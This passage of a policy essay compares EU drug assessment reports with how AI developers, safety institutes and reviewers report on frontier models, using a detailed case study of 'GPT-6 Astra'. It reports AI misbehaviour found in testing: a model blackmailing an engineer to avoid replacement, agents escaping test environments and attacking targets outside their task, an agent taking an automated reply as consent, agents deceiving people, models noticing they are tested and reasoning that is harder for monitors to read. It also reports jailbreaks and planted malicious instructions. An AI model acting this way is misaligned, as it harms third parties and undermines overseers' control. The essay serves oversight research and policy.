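| AISI or CAISI evaluation | Government staff | Their own tests | No | The institute | Before or after release, for selected models |
| Outside review | Independent researchers | The developer's report, their own tests, or both | It may judge the developer's reasons | Reviewers, sometimes subject to the developer's approval | From release day to months later |
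| Audit under the White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | The company's controls and monitoring | No | No public report required | Companies are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026 |

### What developers say about their own models

The developer of a model chooses the tests, interprets the results, decides whether to release it and writes the system card. It is as if a drug company wrote its own assessment report and then voted on it in place of the CHMP. The developer knows the model best, and a system card can contain far more technical detail than an outsider could collect in a few weeks. But readers cannot easily tell whether the developer stopped testing too early or left out a result.

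Small details of a test can change what its result means. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A system card that gives a success rate without the number of attempts could therefore make the same model look either weak or dangerous. Readers of EPARs have a similar problem when an assessor gives a trial result without its confidence interval.

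Some system cards do explain the developer's decision. In the card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic explained that it had applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic also reported embarrassing results. In a fictional test, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Developers' reports, like EPARs, can therefore contain bad news, but the developer does not need anyone outside the company to agree with its conclusions.

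Researchers have measured how much developers disclose, generally looking at more than system cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 items about their models, including training data, testing and use after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed some of the items and added new companies, so the fall does not mean that each company disclosed less. The range of scores is more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which shows that a company can disclose much more than most do.

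*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models. It found that developers' reporting on social impacts, such as bias and environmental harm, was sparse and often superficial, and had declined in some areas. Outside researchers covered several of these subjects in more depth. The study did not concentrate on the catastrophic risks that frontier developers' system cards emphasise, so it cannot show whether reporting on those risks has worsened.

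*The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) is closer to a count of system cards. It covers 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Only four had a system card written specifically for the agent. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Some of these products run on models that have their own system cards, so the underlying model may have been tested even if the agent has no report. But an agent can also use tools and act on other computer systems, and a report on the model alone may not cover those risks.

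No study appears to have systematically measured how long after a model's release its system card comes out, but some have come out weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, labelled as experimental, and published its model card on 16 April, 22 days later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and dated the model card 20 August, 42 days later. These gaps are shorter than the wait for many EPARs, but people were already using both AI models, whereas patients normally cannot buy a medicine before its EPAR comes out.

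### What state laws have changed

California has since made some of this reporting compulsory. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), developers must publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put this information in a system card. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so developers can now face legal consequences for such statements in a system card.

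SB 53 improves on the EMA's procedure for EPARs by requiring developers to explain deletions. A developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years. EMA staff need not mark deletions in an EPAR. However, they decide what to delete, whereas California leaves that choice to the developer.

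In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check them. The public sees more of what companies disclose than of how the government checks it. Large developers send California confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and reports of serious incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish an annual report on incidents, using anonymised and combined information. A government body will write that report, but readers will not learn from it whether a particular model is safe enough.

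According to Ziosi, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet about its reports. SB 53 does not require an independent audit of a model before release. Readers can find out whether a developer used outside evaluators, but the law does not guarantee that they can read the evaluators' own account.

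### Europe's reports to the regulator

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The summary describes the training data and need not cover the model's dangerous capabilities.

The more useful document for judging risk is the model report under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model that could pose systemic risks, normally by the time they put it on the EU market. They must describe their tests and safeguards, explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also include available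 reports from outside evaluators. These model reports come closer to the reasoning in an EPAR's benefit-risk chapter than many system cards do.

The developer writes both the full report and any public summary. The full report is confidential, though the AI Office can read it. Signatories promise to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. They do not have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed.

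The AI Office has begun to check what companies do. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked the largest companies how they had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. In November, it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had escaped from test environments.

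ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office was still analysing the first set of answers and does not appear to have published an evaluation of any model under its new powers. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not a report on each one.

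### When government staff do the testing

In the table, only AISI and CAISI produce accounts that government staff write from tests they ran themselves. In this respect they are more independent than EMA assessors, who rely mainly on companies' studies. AISI, the UK institute, cannot approve or block a model. It tests many models through voluntary agreements with developers.

A clear example is the joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that the two institutes published in December 2024, 13 days after the model's full release. (CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute.) The institutes compared o1 with earlier models on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and software development. On 40 cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best other model the American team tested. That difference is four challenges, which could easily be chance. The report described some of what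 o1 could do, but it did not assess OpenAI's whole case for release or weigh the benefits against the risks.

CAISI showed in September 2025 that it could also evaluate models without the developer's cooperation. It tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. Agents running on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks than agents running on the American models tested. CAISI published a long report, and DeepSeek had no say in the text. However, the US government has an interest in the results, because its AI policy aims to have other countries adopt American models. Outside researchers should therefore repeat the tests where they can.

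Governments also keep many results private. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements giving CAISI's parent agency access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The June executive order could make this worse, because its benchmarking process is classified and officials share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer could help attackers. But the government could often publish its overall finding, the type of test and the main uncertainty without giving attackers instructions.

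### Independent reviews and the new auditors

METR has examined a developer's argument more directly. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might sabotage people's work or undermine human control. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Readers could see both the developer's case and an outside judgement of it. But Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 five months earlier, so the review could not have informed the decision to release it. METR also relied on Anthropic for many of the facts.

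For an earlier report, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and asked OpenAI for confidential information about the model's training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text before publication. METR disclosed this condition, but the arrangement still gave OpenAI more formal control over the report than a drug company has over an EPAR.

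METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, while the EMA depends on industry fees. But METR still needs developers to give it access, and a developer that dislikes a review can refuse to cooperate next time, whereas a drug company that wants an EU authorisation cannot choose another regulator.

The White House accord of September 2026 will bring in more outside reviewers but does little to inform the public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI committed to working with external auditors or evaluators, who will report to a committee of each company's board. The accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and companies later agreed that each company would hire an auditor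 by 31 December 2026 and aim to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies also agreed to announce a process for putting controls in place, but such an announcement would not tell the public what the auditors found.

### Which comes closest to an EPAR

METR's review of the sabotage report is the closest thing to an EPAR that the public can read. Independent experts examined the developer's evidence and reasoning, gave their own conclusion and explained where they disagreed. The government evaluations have more official authority, but they usually report test results without judging the developer's full argument. EU model reports cover more of that argument, but developers write them and most of the text is confidential.

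The review still lacks much of what makes an EPAR useful. METR has no legal right to the data and no power to stop a release. The review covered one type of risk and did not weigh it against the model's benefits, so a reader could not tell whether releasing the model was a good decision overall. No law requires such a review for each new model, or an update when the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Anthropic chose to invite the review, and a developer with a weaker case would have less reason to do so.

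## What a regulator-written report would require of frontier AI approvals

A full counterpart to the EPAR would have to come from a public authority that decides whether an AI model may go on sale and then publishes its reasons. Policy researchers have been proposing such an authority since 2023, often based on drug regulation, but they have said less about what it should publish.

### Proposals that borrow from drug regulation

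In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the US Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh a model's risks against its benefits. That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe before sale*, a detailed proposal for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The proposal was to extend the FDA's principles for high-risk medical devices to these models, according to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*. The institute also pointed out that the FDA approves developers' test protocols, so a company cannot choose its method after seeing the results.

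The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more cautious. In January 2024 it argued that the FDA's approach suits finished applications best, and that applying it to foundation models could raise "potentially intractable challenges" (AI Now Institute, 2024). Its longer report that August, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), drew lessons from the FDA but did not treat it as a road map. One lesson was that review before sale makes the manufacturer show that a product is safe, so the public does not have to show that it caused harm (AI Now Institute, *What Does the FDA Do?*). Another was that regulators should judge safety and efficacy together. Policymakers had concentrated on the risks of AI and had not looked hard enough at whether the systems work, according to the institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*.

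In July 2024, the AI Now Institute thought any approval before sale was a distant prospect. It was less distant by 2026, when some members of Congress wanted mandatory reviews and Anthropic had drafted a US bill that would give the government blocking powers. OpenAI also published a policy paper that AI Now's Sarah Myers West said had "a lot of the sounds of wanting more regulatory oversight", though she was sceptical because OpenAI had lobbied for an administration that opposed regulation.

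None of these proposals appears to require the regulator to write a public assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now mainly discussed what developers should have to show a regulator. A country that copied the FDA in full would also get public reviews, because the FDA publishes its reviewers' documents. But a legislature could easily require approval without requiring publication, as the EU did in 1993 when it made assessment reports available only on request.

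### How an authority would answer a safety case

Under an approval system, the developer would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use. The authority's assessors would treat it as the CHMP treats a company's dossier. They would break the argument into claims, check the evidence for each, and accept the claim, reject it, or accept it on a condition.

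OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, on 3 September 2026 and judged it the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Roughly, this means the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore limited access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities, at first to a group of testers. A safety case for Astra would include the claim that ordinary users cannot get serious help with a cyberattack.

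OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the evidence for that claim. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, and OpenAI let them see which safeguard had blocked an attempt. The companies found none that both defeated OpenAI's policies and left the model capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company then added protections against them.

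An authority might answer, "We accept that the safeguards make misuse much harder, but not that they prevent it, because the developer was still finding workarounds during testing. The developer must report each new workaround to us within five days." The wording and the five-day deadline are invented, but the answer otherwise uses only published facts. It gives readers a judgement on the claim, which they cannot get from the developer's test results alone.

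### The parts of an EPAR and their AI counterparts

OpenAI has already published material on most of the subjects that an EPAR covers.

| Part of an EPAR | Counterpart in an AI approval | What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Who may use which version, through which products and with which safeguards | Standard access; wider cyber access for vetted defenders; stricter refusals for accounts that seem risky |
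| Evidence submitted | A list of all tests, with the tester, model version and safeguards for each | Its own tests and those of several outside groups |
| Benefits | Improvement over the model people already have | Scores on health, coding and defensive security tests |
| Harms | Misuse by people, and unauthorised actions by the model | Detailed results, many from simulations or with safeguards off |
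| Uncertainties | The cause of each doubt and how the authority will deal with it | Limitations, often next to the test concerned |
| Dissent | The reasons of officials who opposed the decision | The roles of its advisory group and leadership, but apparently no dissent |
| Conditions | Monitoring, identity checks and limits on access | All three, with some gaps in coverage |
| Public summary | A plain-language account for users | A seven-point safety overview |
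| Updates | An entry for each change to the model, safeguards or evidence | A dated change log |

OpenAI's change log is better than the equivalent in an EPAR. It gives the date and nature of each revision, including a correction to the health scores after staff found a mistake in the set-up. A reader of an EPAR may have to compare several documents to find such a change.

The approved use would need more detail than the table suggests. OpenAI added a system that monitors Astra for signs that it is acting outside its instructions, but its coverage depends on how a customer connects to the model. The system does not run on one older interface, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. It can send an alert for some other requests but cannot pause the conversation automatically. An authority would have to specify which types of connection it permits, much as the CHMP specifies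 whether patients swallow a medicine or receive it by injection.

The public summary needs the most work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is short, but it contains phrases such as "steganographic CoT reasoning" and "Pareto improvement" that few users would understand. It does disclose the important fact that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI wrote that Astra was better at "staying within its authorized scope" without mentioning that AISI had seen the model attack targets outside its task in a simulation, a finding included in the full system card. Davis and colleagues found the same kind of omission in the EMA's overviews of cancer drugs.

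### An effects table for GPT-6 Astra

The next table is an illustration. No authority chose its rows, and a real assessment would need many more. The table describes dangerous abilities only in general terms.

| Effect | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Source | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: quality of answers to clinicians' questions (0–100 scale) | 64.7 | 60.5 | OpenAI | Graders mark the answers, not patients' health; OpenAI corrected Astra's score after release |
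| Benefit: helping vetted defenders confirm that a software flaw is exploitable | 92% of tasks | 90% of tasks | OpenAI | No figure for how many more flaws defenders repair |
| Risk: solving attack challenges on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 (38%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI | No success against fully hardened targets; AISI's later results suggest greater ability |
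| Risk: completing an attack outside the assigned task, in simulation | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs | AISI | Blocking safeguards were off; the model may have recognised the simulation |
| Risk: serious cyber harm in public use, safeguards on | **No public figure** | **No public figure** | **None** | Public evidence cannot fill this row |
| Benefit: people better off than if OpenAI had kept only the older model | **No public figure** | Baseline | **None** | Public evidence cannot fill this row |

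The two empty rows matter most for approval. The other rows are surrogate endpoints, like tumour shrinkage in a cancer trial. A model that solves more attack challenges is probably more dangerous if misused, but the number it solves does not measure how often people will get past the safeguards or how much damage they will do.

The second row shows why the choice of comparator matters. Under standard access, Astra completed only 2.4% of the tasks because the safeguards blocked the rest. With vetted access, it completed 92%. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, already reached 90% with the same access, so nearly all of the gain comes from the permission rather than the new model. Astra's advantage over Sol was larger in authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, at 77% compared with 66%. A company could exaggerate the new model's benefit by reporting only Astra's results with and without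 vetted access, so an authority should insist on the comparison with the older model too.

Published test results conflict on whether Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI reported in its launch post that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI found Astra completed supply chain attacks more often than Sol did. OpenAI gave the models very hard puzzles and planted two tempting targets nearby, while AISI simulated a security exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Some of AISI's runs ended in attacks on outside software projects. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of temptation without learning a general rule against unauthorised actions.

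AISI's figures also need explaining. According to the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access. AISI's later figure was 29.2%, and the reason is unclear. The EMA published a similar discrepancy in the lecanemab report. An authority that writes its own assessment can ask the testers which figure to use and explain the answer to readers.

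In the AISI test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as consent, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. As a condition of approval, an authority could require products to treat silence or an automated reply as a refusal.

An assessor could also connect results that a developer reports separately. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and found 34 serious signs of misbehaviour from Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model identified these by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. But OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, so some of the 53% drop may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI tells readers to consider the limits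 of monitoring when interpreting its results, but an authority could state this doubt alongside the 53% figure.

The evidence changed within three months. On 1 December, AISI reported that Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 11 runs that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Eleven successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%, which would still be far above Sol's. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

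The test also had serious limitations, listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their goal than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In an EPAR-style report, the authority would add the new result and these limits to the effects table, and say whether it still considered the restrictions on Astra sufficient.

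### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Unlike a medicine, a foundation model has no defined use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from relevant sectors for AI safety* (2023) gives examples of companies adding the same kind of model to search engines, office software, language courses and video games. An authority could not weigh benefits against harms for each of these uses, but it could approve forms of access instead. OpenAI already distinguishes between standard users, vetted defenders and risky accounts, and an authority could assess the worst plausible harms for each group. Regulators of medicine, finance or education would still have to judge the applications in their own fields. Approving access only partly answers AI Now's objection, because the report would cover benefits much less fully than an EPAR does.

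AI also has no equivalent of a pivotal trial. Investigators can randomly assign patients to a medicine and count deaths, but they cannot ethically give a model to a random half of hackers and count the attacks. Rare harms are hard to measure even in simulation. If 500 test runs produce no attack, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or 6,000 attacks in a million similar tasks. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, which a medicine does not. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra and found that it showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not strong evidence either way.

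Still, AI tests are cheaper to repeat than drug trials. Astra's successful attacks on AISI's network cost a median of $429 each. An authority could approve the test plan in advance, run some of the tests itself and have a second team repeat the most important ones. It could also report, beside each result, how often the model appeared to detect that it was being tested. Together, these steps would provide stronger evidence than a developer's unrepeated result, though weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

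Publishing some findings could help attackers. OpenAI withheld the names of products in which Astra had found unknown flaws, because the makers might not have repaired the flaws yet. It also keeps an internal safeguards report and publishes only a summary. An authority would have to withhold similar material, but it could safely publish most of what readers need. The effects table above, for example, gives values, sources and doubts without explaining how to carry out an attack. The authority could withhold details of unrepaired flaws until a stated date, though outside experts could not fully check its reasoning until then. Some details would have to stay secret permanently.

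Models and their safeguards also change faster than most medicines. By the end of September, OpenAI had added two smaller models and an always-on agent to the Astra system card. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, two weeks before AISI published results for it, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. This is a reasonable point about public risk, but it also means readers need to know exactly which version a report covers.

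The EU's system of variations offers a partial solution. An authority could require a new assessment when a developer retrains a model, gives it new tools, weakens a safeguard or opens restricted abilities to more people. Smaller changes would need only a dated entry. The EMA's experience suggests that the law should define these categories, because the agency's freedom to decide which changes are important has left many of its reasons unpublished.

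Finally, the authority would depend on the developer for access and often for expertise. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and could see the model's reasoning for two of them. AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra when it worked as an agent. In long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries AISI was supposed to receive were missing. An approval law could solve most of these access problems. If the developer bore the burden of proof, as drug companies do in the EU, the authority could refuse approval, or approve only a restricted version, until the testers had what they needed.

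Expertise is harder to secure by law. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests with seven models to compare two simulated networks, and agents acted in ways that the institute had not authorised. Some tried to deceive real people. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, mistakes in the set-up sometimes led the agents to conclude wrongly that the task could not be solved within its limits. AISI published an account of what went wrong and later tightened its security. A public authority would also make mistakes, and it should report them in its assessments when they affect a result. The alternative is to rely on developers, who have had similar accidents and also have a product to sell.

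### Whether an authority could keep up

The EMA's assessment limit is 210 days, or 30 weeks, not counting clock-stops. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a leading model held first place for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, about four models would take and lose the lead during one review. If an authority had started a 210-day assessment of Astra on the day OpenAI released it, the assessment would end on 1 April 2027, more than four months after the release of GPT-6.2.

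Copying the 210 days would therefore make little sense. But much of the work could happen before a developer is ready to release a model. OpenAI first used Astra internally, and the authority could begin its tests at that stage. It could also assess a developer's safeguards and testing methods once and check only what had changed for the next model. A model that is clearly no more dangerous than an approved one could have a much shorter review.

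A limit of 30 days would match the longest review under the voluntary American scheme and would give testers ten times as long as Apollo had. But 30 days is about 60% of the time a typical leading model stays ahead, so a developer that waited while its rivals did not could lose most of its advantage. If every developer had to wait, their ranking would change less, but the public would get useful improvements a month later. Companies outside the authority's jurisdiction might not wait at all. The delay is easier to justify for models such as Astra that are near a dangerous threshold than for every update.

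### Rules for a better report

Governments designing an AI report can avoid several weaknesses of EPARs, because researchers have already documented them.

| Rule | Finding that supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model version, safeguards, number of attempts, comparator and margin of error for each test | Picavet and colleagues found no measure of variability for 34 of 108 studies in EPARs | More work for assessors; a fixed list can become outdated |
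| List every planned test, including those that contradict the safety case | Erhel and colleagues found that 9 of 26 psychiatric EPARs left out a comparison with an established medicine | A longer report; developers may avoid tests they expect to fail |
| Keep important doubts after resolving them, with a sentence on how | The EMA deletes most of them, and readers can follow those about lecanemab mainly because the company appealed | More text, some of which could help attackers |
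| Put the number of dissenters and their main reason on the first page | The lecanemab dissent starts on page 340 of 342 | Political or commercial pressure on officials |
| Publish within a fixed number of days and no later than the release | EU law says only "immediately", and Prescrire documented late EPARs | Rushed writing or a later release |
| Mark each deletion and give the type of reason | EMA staff need not mark deletions in EPARs, so readers cannot detect them | Staff time; even a label can hint at a weakness |
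| Test the summary on readers | Raynor and Bryant found that readers could find and understand only 6 of 19 points in an EMA summary | A few days and some money for each summary |

The rule about listing all tests works only if the authority records each plan before the developer has the result. Otherwise a developer can describe a disappointing test as informal and leave it out. Exploratory tests should probably be exempt from detailed reporting, since researchers need freedom to look for new dangers, but the developer should have to report any serious danger these tests reveal. OpenAI has shown that developers can report flawed tests. In the Astra system card, it gave final results for two biology tests it was retiring and explained their flaws. In one test, the name of a setting had let some versions of the model guess how many answers were correct.

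The same example shows why the list of required items should not name particular tests. OpenAI also retired two cybersecurity tests because its models had become too good for the tests to be informative. If a law required developers to report those scores, companies would comply for years while giving readers little information. The law should specify the facts a reader needs about any test, and the authority should update the tests.

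Publishing named dissents could cause problems for an AI authority that the EMA has largely avoided. The CHMP has members from 27 countries, so a dissenting member does not oppose an employer. An AI authority might have a handful of senior officials who report to one minister, and a named dissent could damage their careers or give a company someone to lobby. Publishing the reasons and the number of dissenters without names would reduce that risk. However, readers could not see whether a dissenter had led the assessment, which mattered in the case of atezolizumab. The report should therefore at least state each dissenter's role if that does not identify them.

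Testing the summary need not delay publication. The authority could test a standard format in advance with the kinds of people who use the models. It could then check each new summary with ten people, the number Raynor and Bryant used in each round, while assessors finish the report. For Astra, the authority could ask readers whether the model ever attacked targets outside its task and whether anyone knows how often that happens in public use. The summary would fail if readers thought that the model had never attacked such targets, or that someone had measured how often it does so in public use.
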